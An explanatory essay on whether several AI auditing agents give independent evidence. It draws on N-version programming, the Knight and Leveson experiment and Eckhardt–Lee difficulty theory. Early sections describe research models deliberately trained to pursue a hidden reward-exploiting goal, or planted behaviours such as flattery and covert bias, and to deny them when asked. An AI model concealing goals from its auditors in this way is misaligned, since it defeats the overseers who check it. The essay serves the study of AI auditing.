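# Do several AI interpreters give independent evidence? Correlated failures and the lessons of N-version programming

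## What would it mean for several AI interpreters to give independent evidence?

An AI interpreter is an AI system, usually a language model equipped with tools, that examines another AI model, called the target model, and reports what it finds. Developers and researchers use interpreters to look for problems that ordinary testing can miss, such as a goal that a model acquired in training and does not disclose. Five clean reports from interpreters made by different companies or built on different principles can justify more confidence than one. How much more depends on whether the interpreters miss the same things. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they began running separately written programs side by side in the hope that the programs would not all be wrong at once, and much of what is known about it comes from their experience.

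### What an interpreter does, and why one is not enough

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a language model with a hidden goal that the AI company Anthropic built in 2025. The researchers taught the model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. Its goal became to do whatever reward models rate highly. An interpreter receives this target model and a question, roughly "does it have a hidden goal, and if so what?" In one run, an Anthropic agent read the target's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output), hypothesized that the target recommended bottled water too often, went back to the target to check, and found that it did. The agent combined white-box methods (reading activations or weights) with black-box methods (sending prompts and reading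 the replies), then reported what it took the goal to be.

People could do this work themselves, and in the original exercise four human teams did. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives two reasons for automating it. Audits take a lot of expert time, and the number of models to audit keeps growing. It is also hard to measure how good human auditors are, because a team that has learned the answer cannot attempt the same target again, whereas a developer can start a hundred copies of an agent from the same state and count how many succeed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes a drawback of automation. Human investigators are at least somewhat independent of one another, while a single explainer model carries its systematic errors into everything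 it analyses. One safeguard the survey proposes is to repeat the analysis with different underlying models and review the cases where the explanations disagree. Cases where the models agree would not get that review, so the safeguard works only to the extent that the models err in different places.

An interpreter can fail to report a problem the model has (a miss) or report one it doesn't have (a false alarm). To count either error, researchers need targets for which they know the right answer. They usually make these by deliberately training a hidden trait, called a planted behaviour, into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 such targets covering 14 behaviours, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The targets were also trained not to admit the behaviour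 when asked. The interpreter, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, worked on a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments). It then had to name ten candidate behaviours, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. With only ordinary chat as a tool, the interpreter succeeded in 35.5% of runs. On the hardest group of targets, its success rate averaged over all the tools was 22.2%.

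At that level, a clean report is weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose that 100 models in 1,000 have a hidden behaviour, and that an interpreter finds 35.5% of these and never raises a false alarm. It returns clean reports on the 900 sound models and on about 64 of the others, so a model with a clean report still has a 6.7% chance of hiding something, against 10% before anyone looked. This example is generous to the interpreter in one respect, because the AuditBench agent knew that there was something to find and had ten guesses at it. But better tools can find more. The best one, which had a second model write many varied prompts for the target, raised the success rate to 58.0%. AuditBench contains no sound models, so it cannot measure how often an interpreter raises a false alarm. A 2026 Anthropic test allows for both missed behaviours and false alarms. In it, a human auditor working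 with an automated agent had to say which of five models were saboteurs, when three were and two were benign.

A good score may also not reflect good investigation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the common test of whether agents reproduce earlier human analyses can hide that an agent has memorised those analyses or relies on superficial cues. Such an interpreter might do well on published cases and badly on a new one.

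There is some evidence that running several interpreters helps. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five language models look for defects in the tests that researchers use to score AI agents. The best single model found 54.2% of 24 known issues, while the five together found 20 of the 24, or 83.3%. These models were auditing tests rather than other models, and pooling their findings also pools their errors. A similar pattern appears among interpreters of models. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations that another auditing tool had held with the target, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but it succeeded on different behaviours. It identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

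Even repeated runs of one interpreter can add something. Anthropic's agent found the hidden goal of the 2025 target in 13% of single runs, and in 42% of attempts when many runs worked in parallel and a further loop combined their findings. If the runs were independent, four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time. The many parallel runs did no better than that, which suggests that the runs tended to fail together or that the combining step lost right answers among wrong ones. We can't tell which from these two figures alone.

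### N-version programming and its conjecture

Engineers have long made hardware more reliable by duplicating it, so that when one component fails, another takes over. This method does not carry over simply to software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that identical copies of a program contain identical design mistakes, so an input that triggers a mistake in one copy triggers it in all of them. The natural defence is to use versions with different code.

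In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a way to get independent evidence, which they called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating. The programs run on the same inputs, and a decision procedure compares their outputs and picks one, typically the majority answer. Airbus used software diversity of this general kind on the A320 and its successors, although certification did not rest on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777, reasoning that keeping teams apart would restrict the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements. Separation is therefore worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh the loss of those conversations.

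Chen and Avizienis conjectured that if programming efforts are independent, identical faults in two or more versions should become much rarer. The conjecture is about faults, which differ from failures. A *fault* is a defect in a system, while a *failure* is a wrong result on a particular input. A calendar program that mishandles 29 February has its fault every day but fails only on that date. Littlewood and colleagues picture all the inputs a program might receive as a space, and the inputs it gets wrong as a region within it, called the failure set. A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more systems fail on the same input, which means the input lies where their failure sets overlap.

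Programs can fail on the same inputs without having a fault in common. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a defence of their test of N-version programming, John Knight and Nancy Leveson report that many of the faults that made their programs fail together were seemingly unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the code. A vote compares outputs, so it makes no difference whether two wrong outputs have the same origin. Even if the conjecture about identical faults were true, the versions could still fail together often enough to defeat the scheme.

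Avizienis himself moved between the two claims. In papers from 1985 that Knight and Leveson quote, he argued that independently written versions are unlikely to contain the same errors, and he restated this as the errors being "uncorrelated". "Unlikely" can't be tested because it has no number attached. A lack of correlation is a much stronger and statistically precise claim, which Knight and Leveson tested on 27 versions of one program and rejected.

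The vocabulary applies fairly well to interpreters. The input is a target model and a question about it, the output is a report, and a failure is a miss or a false alarm. The fault is whatever in the interpreter leads to the wrong report, perhaps a gap in its training or a tool that examines the wrong part of the network. However, a program normally repeats its mistake whenever it gets the same input, while an interpreter built on a language model has some probability of failing on a given target, so it may fail in one run and succeed in the next. On one AuditBench target, a model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the chat-only agent was right in 1 run out of 16.

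### Two interpreters that each miss one problem in ten

Suppose 1,000 target models each have a problem, and two interpreters each miss 10% of the problems. Each interpreter then passes 100 of the models as clean. The number that both pass depends on how often they miss the same problems.

If the two interpreters are copies that always return the same report, the second also misses all 100 targets that the first missed, so it adds nothing. *Statistical independence* means that one system's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. If the interpreters are independent in this sense, the second misses only its usual 10% of those 100 targets, or about 10, and the rate at which both miss a target is 10% of 10%, or 1%. With five independent interpreters of this quality, the rate at which all five miss would be one in 100,000, which no single interpreter is likely to reach by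 improving.

Real pairs will mostly fall somewhere in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the general formula in a paper on AI auditors. For two systems that each miss with probability p, and whose misses have correlation ρ (0 for independent systems, 1 for perfect copies), the probability that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p at 10% and a correlation of only 0.1, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 1.9%, almost double the rate under independence. At a correlation of 0.5 it gives 5.5%, so the second interpreter cuts misses by a little under half, compared with 90% under independence. A modest correlation is enough to remove most of the benefit, and the better the interpreters are, the smaller the correlation needed, because p² shrinks much faster than p. The correlation can also be negative. Littlewood and colleagues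 note that engineers would prefer this even to independence, since each system would then be strongest where the other is weakest. Two interpreters with a 10% miss rate might then, in principle, never both miss the same thing.

All this assumes that a warning from either interpreter is enough to raise concern. This rule also increases false alarms. If each interpreter independently flags 10% of sound models by mistake, at least one of them flags 19%. Requiring both to flag a model lowers the false alarm rate to 1%, but it raises the miss rate to 19% if each independently misses 10% of unsound models. Independence makes the reports more informative under either rule, but there is still a trade-off between false alarms and misses.

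### Three things that "independent" can mean

The formula needs one specific kind of independence, and people who recommend several interpreters often have another kind in mind.

Two systems may be independent in the sense that separate teams built them. This is the sense of independence in the 1977 conjecture, and it is close to what auditors traditionally mean by the word, which is that the examiner does not answer to the party being examined. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish who controls an auditor from which components the auditor shares with the system it audits. Two companies with no ties to each other may well offer interpreters that run on the same language model.

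Two systems may also be independent because they reason by different routes. If one interpreter interviews the target and another reads its activations, a flaw in interviewing technique should not affect the second. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this ontic independence, which holds when lines of evidence rest on different materials, assumptions or theories. They argue that ontic independence, as usually understood, is not enough to conclude that agreement makes a hypothesis more likely to be true.

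Finally, two systems may fail independently, in the statistical sense defined above. Only this kind of independence justifies multiplying 10% by 10%. The probability that both interpreters miss is always the probability that A misses times the probability that B misses *given that A has missed*. B's ordinary miss rate can replace that last term only if the two are equal, and who built the interpreters or how they work does not make them equal.

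Littlewood and colleagues arrange the three in a chain: different people and practices are supposed to produce different programs, which are supposed to fail on different inputs. They call this an informal belief, and each link can break. The Knight and Leveson programs came from separate programmers at two universities and still failed together. Different methods can also miss the same thing. In most runs, AuditBench's chat-only agent missed one behaviour, the praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped, although they work quite differently from chat. A method that made the target write the user's side of the conversation exposed the behaviour, because the target produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Some targets may be hard for nearly every interpreter. Reliability theorists describe this with a *difficulty function*, which gives, for each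 input, the probability that a system drawn at random from a population of possible systems fails on it.

Separate builders are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for independent failure. A single team could build two interpreters and deliberately make the second strong where the first is weak. Engineers call deliberate diversity *forced diversity*, as when a project manager requires each team to use a different programming language. Having separate builders is one reason to expect less overlap in failures, but how much less has to be measured.

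### What can differ, and where the evidence comes from

The interpreters on a panel can differ in developer, model family (the line of related language models on which the interpreter runs) and method. Varying one of these does not necessarily vary the others. The AuditBench agent worked with 13 tool configurations on one model, so its method varied but its model family did not. Two interpreters from different developers may share a family, and two from different families may share a tool. A *common cause* is anything that several systems share and that makes them fail together. It can lie outside the models, in a training corpus or in the wording of the question that all the interpreters receive.

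Evidence on how far such variation reduces coincident failure comes, in decreasing amounts, from software, language models and AI interpreters. Software engineers have studied the question in programs since the 1970s, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) extends this work to programs written by AI systems. For language models, the evidence comes mainly from question answering, where right answers are easy to check. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), for instance, found that models from six laboratories tended to fail on the same questions, although how strongly depended on the grading method. For interpreters, hit rates on planted behaviours are available for individual tools, but no published study appears to have measured how often interpreters that differ in developer, family and method miss the same target. Any figure for their joint miss rate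 must therefore be inferred, for now, from programs and question answering.

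## What did Knight and Leveson find, and did it survive its critics?

By the mid-1980s, engineers already trusted separately written programs to make up for each other's mistakes. Two programs controlled the Airbus A310's wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways controlled signals and points around Gothenburg with two programs, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed. Some advocates went further and argued that if a vote could outweigh the errors of any one program, each program could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggestion was that hobbyists could supply the software by mail order.

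These arguments assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Earlier experimenters had either taken this for granted or used designs that could not test it. In two experiments, they counted an output as correct whenever both programs gave it, so they could not have noticed a mistake that both programs made. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported what they described as the first experiment able to give clear evidence either way.

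### Twenty-seven programs for one missile interceptor

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, all in advanced classes, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The problem came from an aerospace company. Each program reads up to 100 radar echoes, given as points on a plane, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines them according to rules supplied with the input. Including the intermediate steps, a program produces 241 true-or-false results for each input. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing on an input if any of the 241 was wrong or if the program hit an error such as the square root of a negative number.

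An ambiguous specification would have made the programs fail together for a trivial reason. The Research Triangle Institute had run into ambiguities when it used the same problem in an earlier experiment with three programs, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another, answered questions only by electronic mail, and sent the answer to everyone when a question exposed a flaw in the specification. They let the students use any reference books because two companies might well consult the same ones.

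Knight and Leveson gave each student fifteen sample inputs with the right answers. Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. They generated a different set for each program, because a single set would have removed the same faults from every program and hidden some of the shared faults they were looking for. A program could easily pass with a fault still in its code. For example, a program that fails on seven inputs in 10,000 would pass about 87% of the time.

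Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all the programs on one million random inputs. The experimenters checked the answers against a 28th program, which they called the gold program and which had already run on several million test cases for the Research Triangle Institute. A mistake it shared with all 27 of the students' programs would have gone undetected, but that could only have made coincident failures look rarer than they were. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of service, assuming that the radar picks up something unusual every ten minutes.

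### The test of independence

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Of the 27, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average failure rate was 0.0007. Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

But the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, and four on 242. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

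Some coincidences would happen even among independent programs, so Knight and Leveson worked out how many to expect. Write p₁ to p₂₇ for the failure rates of the individual programs. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one fails is the sum, over all the programs, of the probability that this program fails and the others don't:

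P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇).

Whatever remains is the probability that two or more fail:

Pmore = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

The published failure counts give P₀ = 0.981165 and P₁ = 0.018708, which leaves about 0.000127 for Pmore. If the versions failed independently, we would therefore expect about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs, about a tenth of the number that occurred.

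To rule out luck, Knight and Leveson compared the gap with the ordinary scatter of such a count. If K is the observed number of coincident failures and n the number of inputs, then

z = (K − nPmore) / √(nPmore(1 − Pmore))

measures the gap in standard deviations. Independent programs would produce a z above 2.33 only 1% of the time. The paper gives z as 100.51. (The published counts give 100.2.) Since the model has no other doubtful ingredient, Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

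Failures shared by three or more programs depart even further from the prediction. Under independence they should occur on fewer than one input in a million, but they occurred on 704. Among pairs, program 3 from Virginia and program 20 from Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected under independence. Program 7 from Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and programs 12 and 14 from Irvine both failed on all of them, so a vote among the three would have had no correct majority on any of those inputs. Other pairs were close to independent. Program 22, the least reliable, failed together with program 6 on 15 inputs, compared with 11 expected. Knight and Leveson expected readers to suspect that students at one university, with similar training, were making the same mistakes, but in their preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities.

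A very small correlation was enough to produce all this. From the published counts, an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. If we treat the 27 programs as equally reliable, the formula for joint misses in the previous section gives a correlation of roughly 0.018. It might seem reasonable to treat two programs with such a low correlation as independent, but doing so would underestimate how often they fail together by a factor of about 26. The same correlation would hardly matter between weak systems. AuditBench's best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, and two interpreters of that quality would both miss it 17.6% of the time if independent and 18.1% of the time with a correlation of 0.018. Knight and Leveson's result is mainly a warning about very reliable systems, where people hope redundancy will bring the failure rate close to zero.

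### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. Many were ordinary slips that occurred in only one program. For example, one student passed a function the y-coordinate of the wrong point, which made the program fail 1,297 times in a million. The shared faults were more obscure, and the paper describes two of them.

The specification requires programs to compare angles, and four of the 27 compared the cosines instead. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs worked with limited precision, and the cosine hardly changes with the angle when the angle is small. A difference of one degree changes the cosine by about 0.017 near a right angle but by only 0.00015 near zero. In borderline cases, comparing cosines therefore gave a different answer from comparing angles. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each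 of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times, so programs with the same fault can still fail mostly on different inputs.

The other shared fault was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. One test computes the angle at one of the points, which is zero if that point is at an end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The counts differed because the students had built the test into different algorithms, but the first program also failed on all 37 inputs that the second failed on. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis, and this one to gaps in their understanding of geometry. They did not think a better specification would have prevented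 either.

In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. They offered two explanations without choosing between them. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Alternatively, people may make many individual mistakes, but compilers and testing catch most of these, leaving the shared ones.

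In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code and found that programs failed together for two reasons. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors. In others the errors were apparently different, but the failures were still correlated because certain special cases among the inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

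Programs with unrelated faults can still fail on the same inputs. Suppose that two programs must decide whether three points fit inside a circle. One divides by the area of the triangle that the points form, which goes wrong as the area approaches zero. The other starts from the angle at one of the points and mishandles angles near 180 degrees. A reviewer who compared the code would find no common fault, but three points that lie almost on a line can trigger both mistakes. Such inputs also tend to come in blocks. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) reports an attempt to map the failures of some of the programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment by varying two coordinates of an input on a fine grid and holding the others fixed. Every grid point inside the boundary of a failure region gave a wrong answer. The regions varied enormously in size. One could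 be mapped in steps of 0.2, while another, from a different fault in the same program, needed steps of a millionth. If two programs each have a block of failures around the same kind of input, they will fail together wherever the blocks overlap.

### The critics

Almost all the published criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had proposed N-version programming with Chen, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had not really tested the method, because N-version programming was a disciplined process with its own rules and the experiment had measured only the quality of a casual classroom exercise. Avizienis conjectured that applying the process rigorously would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in print in January 1990, after nearly five years, and complained that none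 of the critical papers had appeared in a refereed journal.

The critics cited a later UCLA experiment in which teams wrote flight control software in six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Testing after acceptance exposed five more faults, including one identical pair. Lyu and Avizienis presented this result as different from Knight and Leveson's.

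This evidence is about faults, but the disputed claim was about failures. A program's fault count can be a poor guide to how often it fails. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, program 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while program 22 had three and failed 9,656 times. The UCLA experiment also ran its programs on only 1,000 inputs. On that many inputs, all 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs would have produced about one coincident failure, so the test would probably have missed the same degree of dependence among the six UCLA programs.

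Knight and Leveson give the published figures in their reply. Chen's early experiment ran seven programs, three of which the experimenters had written. Kelly's experiment used eighteen programs that students had written from specifications in three languages. Four universities ran the NASA experiment jointly.

| Experiment | Programs | Inputs | Failure rate of an average program | Failure rate of an average trio | Independent failures? |
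|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | No |
| Chen | 7 | 32 | no figure | 0.10 | no test |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | no test |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | No |
| UCLA, six languages | 6 | 1,000 | no figure | no figure | no test |

The comparison counters the charge that the 27 programs were of poor quality. The available failure rates for the UCLA experiments are far higher than those of the 27 programs, although Knight and Leveson concede that the comparison with Kelly may be unfair because he may have picked difficult inputs on purpose. The comparison also shows that the experiments cited against them had not tested independence.

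Joseph called 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures fell short of what such software needs, and said they had never claimed otherwise. They had kept the acceptance test short to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study, and the students had already tested the programs themselves. In a study of eight other programs, Leveson and Timothy Shimeall had found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made some sense, because the people who design the tests may overlook the same cases as the people who write the programs.

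Avizienis and Lyu also objected that Knight and Leveson's programmers had worked alone during a term, whereas the UCLA programmers had worked in pairs, full time and for pay, over a summer. But both groups were students, and Knight and Leveson could not see why a salary would stop people from making similar errors. They pointed to one participant at Irvine with more than ten years of professional experience, whose failures correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none. They suspected that students might make more varied mistakes than professionals, but no experiment had tested this.

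Joseph objected to how the experiment had counted failures. Programs can fail on the same input and still give different wrong answers, and he argued that a vote goes wrong only when the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that finds no majority has also failed, since its purpose is to keep working when some of its parts fail. They also reported that a student at Virginia had repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 results, with the same outcome.

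Avizienis and Lyu thought Knight and Leveson's problem was too small to leave much room for diversity, since its specification had six pages and UCLA's had 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. The UCLA team had itself admitted that part of the specification was overspecified and had limited the diversity of the programs. If so, the small number of identical faults is weak evidence about programs whose programmers were free to choose their own designs. Voting among several systems faces a related difficulty, because the more precisely the systems must agree on what to compare, the more of their design they have to share.

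Avizienis even rejected the word "experiment", because it implies that others can repeat the procedure. But Knight and Leveson had published their specification so that others could repeat the experiment. In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it by giving the specification to AI coding agents. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N version programming* (2026) compares this repetition with the original.

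The reply mostly shows that the critics had no data on the point at issue. It does not show that a more disciplined process would have left the correlation unchanged. Brilliant and colleagues thought minor differences in how the software was developed would not have a major effect, but they based that judgement on the same 27 programs.

### The NASA experiment

The best evidence on whether the development process matters came from other programs. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, studied twenty versions of an aerospace application, which sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. Knight was a co-author, and so was Kelly, one of the critics. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA programmers used a method closely related to that of the UCLA experiment. As in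 Knight and Leveson's own experiment, the programs did not fail independently.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, examined the faults in these programs. Each program read sensors on four faces of an instrument, worked out which had failed, and estimated acceleration from the rest. To find a faulty face, it checked whether the readings from each of the six pairs of faces agreed within tolerance. Normally one bad face puts the three pairs it belongs to out of tolerance. For some inputs, though, two sound faces also disagreed. This put either four pairs out of tolerance or three pairs that had no face in common. Five programs from three of the universities mishandled the four-pair case, and three of these five also mishandled the other case. The programmers had generally assumed that such cases would never occur.

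The code differed in each case. One program treated four, five and six disagreements alike and shut the whole system down. Another checked the pairs in a fixed order and went wrong in only 3 of the 15 ways four pairs can disagree. Even so, the failures clustered in the same unusual situations. The programmers were at different universities and had followed a more controlled process than Knight and Leveson's students, but they still overlooked the same thing.

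*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which also describes a project with twenty programs, reports a milder result. System testing exposed 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% showed any positive correlation. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have found them easily. The only two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. This gives some support to the critics, since better specifications and testing would have removed most of the overlap.

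But the 12% covers all the faults that turned up during system testing, while Knight and Leveson's "about half" covers only those that remained after the students had debugged their programs and passed the acceptance test. If testing removes individual mistakes more easily than shared ones, the shared proportion will rise as the programs improve. Knight and Leveson offered this as the second of their two explanations. The UCLA figures are consistent with it, with one identical pair among 82 faults before acceptance and one among five afterwards, but two pairs are too few to establish it.

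Two outside researchers at NASA, Butler and Finelli, wrote in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that experiments by other researchers had confirmed Knight and Leveson's conclusion. The argument over N-version programming itself continued. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called reliability and the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu had been one of the critics, and Vouk had worked on the NASA experiment. By then the open question was how large the correlation is under good conditions, a much narrower disagreement than that of the 1980s.

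### What voting still achieved

Knight and Leveson limited their result to the one problem they had studied and did not conclude that N-version programming fails. They wrote, "The result may or may not extend to other programs, we do not know." Their programs were only a few hundred lines long, so the experiment could not show the faults that arise where components connect, as many do in large systems. They thought that using more versions might still achieve the required reliability, provided that engineers predicted it with a model that allows for coincident failures. They also advised engineers to defer the method in crucial systems until there was more evidence. Their reply quotes the conclusion of the 1986 paper as limiting this advice to cases where the reliability analysis has assumed independence, but a manuscript of the paper does not contain that condition.

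Voting still made failures much rarer. The average program in the experiment failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average trio, taking the majority answer, failed on about 40, or about 17 times less often. Most of the expected gain was lost, since the published counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, a trio would have failed on roughly one input in a million, more than 600 times less often than a single program. In the NASA experiment, the average trio failed 30 times less often than the average program. The software engineer Les Hatton later used results of this kind to argue for using several versions.

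The averages do not show that six of the 27 programs never failed. Any one of these alone would have beaten the average trio, which matters to anyone choosing between several systems and one better system. An acceptance test of 200 inputs could not have identified these six, because most of the programs that did fail would usually pass it too. In their reply, Knight and Leveson note that of all the university experiments, only Shimeall and Leveson's had compared N-version programming with other ways of spending the same money, such as more sophisticated testing or formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification).

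The benefit of voting was not large enough to settle whether N-version programming was safe enough for aircraft. US regulators required failures of critical systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice meant no more than one failure in a billion hours, and Knight and Leveson knew of no demonstration that N-version programming could guarantee this. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could demonstrate it. In one of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for a hundred years would most likely never see a coincident failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate the failure rate of a three-program system at about three in ten billion per hour, when the true rate is hundreds of times higher. An experiment can therefore show that systems fail together if they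 do so often enough to be observed, but years without a coincident failure do not establish that very reliable systems fail independently.

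## Why do separately built systems fail on the same inputs?

Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs can fail together, but they left the reason open. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had derived one possible reason in a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They proved that if some inputs are harder than others, even programs written in complete isolation from one another will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The argument does not depend on anything specific to software, so it also applies to AI interpreters.

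### The Eckhardt and Lee model

Programmers might write many different programs from one specification, some more likely than others, and writing a program can be treated as drawing one at random from this population. The difficulty function θ(x), which Eckhardt and Lee called the intensity of coincident errors, is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. If θ(x) is 0.3, then 30% of draws produce a program that fails on x. For interpreters, the input is a target model that has a problem, the population consists of the interpreters that developers might build, and θ(x) is the probability that an interpreter drawn from it misses the problem in target x.

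If two systems are drawn separately, each fails on a given input x with probability θ(x), whatever the other does, because nothing connects the two draws. The probability that both fail on x is therefore θ(x)². The two systems' failures are independent on any given input, which is about the most that keeping the builders apart could achieve.

But nobody knows in advance which input will come next. The overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. If E stands for this average, then

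P(both fail) = E[θ²].

A single system fails at the rate E[θ], so two independent systems would fail together at the rate E[θ]². The difference between E[θ²] and E[θ]² is the variance of θ, which measures how widely difficulty is spread around its average:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

This variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the two systems fail together more often than independent systems would.

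Eckhardt and Lee give an example with coins. Someone tosses two coins under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under the first condition and a 60% chance under the second, and neither coin affects the other. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time (half of 16% plus half of 36%) instead of 25%. Seeing one tail makes the second condition more likely, and so makes another tail more likely.

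In the same way, one system's failure is evidence that the input is hard. Dividing the joint failure rate by E[θ] gives the probability that the second system fails when the first has failed:

E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) uses the example of a computer-controlled aircraft. Landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in calm air, so if one program fails and we know nothing else, the conditions were probably difficult. In the worst case, all the systems fail on the same inputs and no others, so a second system adds nothing.

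Low failure rates do not make systems more independent, because their dependence comes from how much difficulty (θ) varies across inputs. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but the rate at which pairs failed together implies that the standard deviation of θ was about five times that average.

### Why some inputs are harder

Inputs can be difficult for mechanical reasons as well as intellectual ones. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes one that he and his colleagues found in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. The experimenters could switch individual faults on and off to measure how often any two caused failures together. Some pairs of faults with little in common caused coincident failures far more often than independence would predict.

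The explanation lay in how the programs computed one output, which was 1 if any of several conditions was true. A program that got one condition wrong still gave the right output whenever another condition was true. The mistake showed only when all the other conditions were false, which happened on the same inputs for every program. Suppose the other conditions are all false on 10% of inputs, and two programs each get their own condition wrong 1% of the time, independently. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, and both fail on 0.001%, which is ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Bishop calls this error masking. The problem that Knight and Leveson set their students contains many such "or" operations, and he suggests it may be close to a worst case for this effect. But the NASA programs left little room for masking and still failed together, so masking cannot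 be the only cause.

Something similar could happen with interpreters. Suppose an interpreter reports a problem whenever it finds any one of several signs. If a target shows five signs, an interpreter that cannot detect one of them will probably still find another. If the target shows only one, an interpreter that cannot detect that sign will miss the problem. Two interpreters with unrelated blind spots would then tend to miss the same targets, those with few signs.

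### Easy and hard targets

To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose that 80% of targets are easy, with θ = 0.0125, and 20% are hard, with θ = 0.45. The average miss rate is 10%, as in the earlier example of two interpreters. The numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has measured θ for a population of interpreters. But difficulty varies widely for at least one interpreter. AuditBench's chat-only agent nearly always found the hidden concern for animal welfare but usually missed the tendency to defer to mistaken users.

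Out of 1,000 targets, the first interpreter misses 10 of the 800 easy ones and 90 of the 200 hard ones. A second interpreter, drawn separately, misses 45% of those 90 and almost none of those 10. The two therefore miss about 41 of the same targets, or 4.1%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The formula gives the same result by adding the square of the average miss rate, 0.01, to the variance of the miss rate across targets, 0.0306. In the earlier formula for joint misses, this is a correlation of 0.34, although the builders worked separately.

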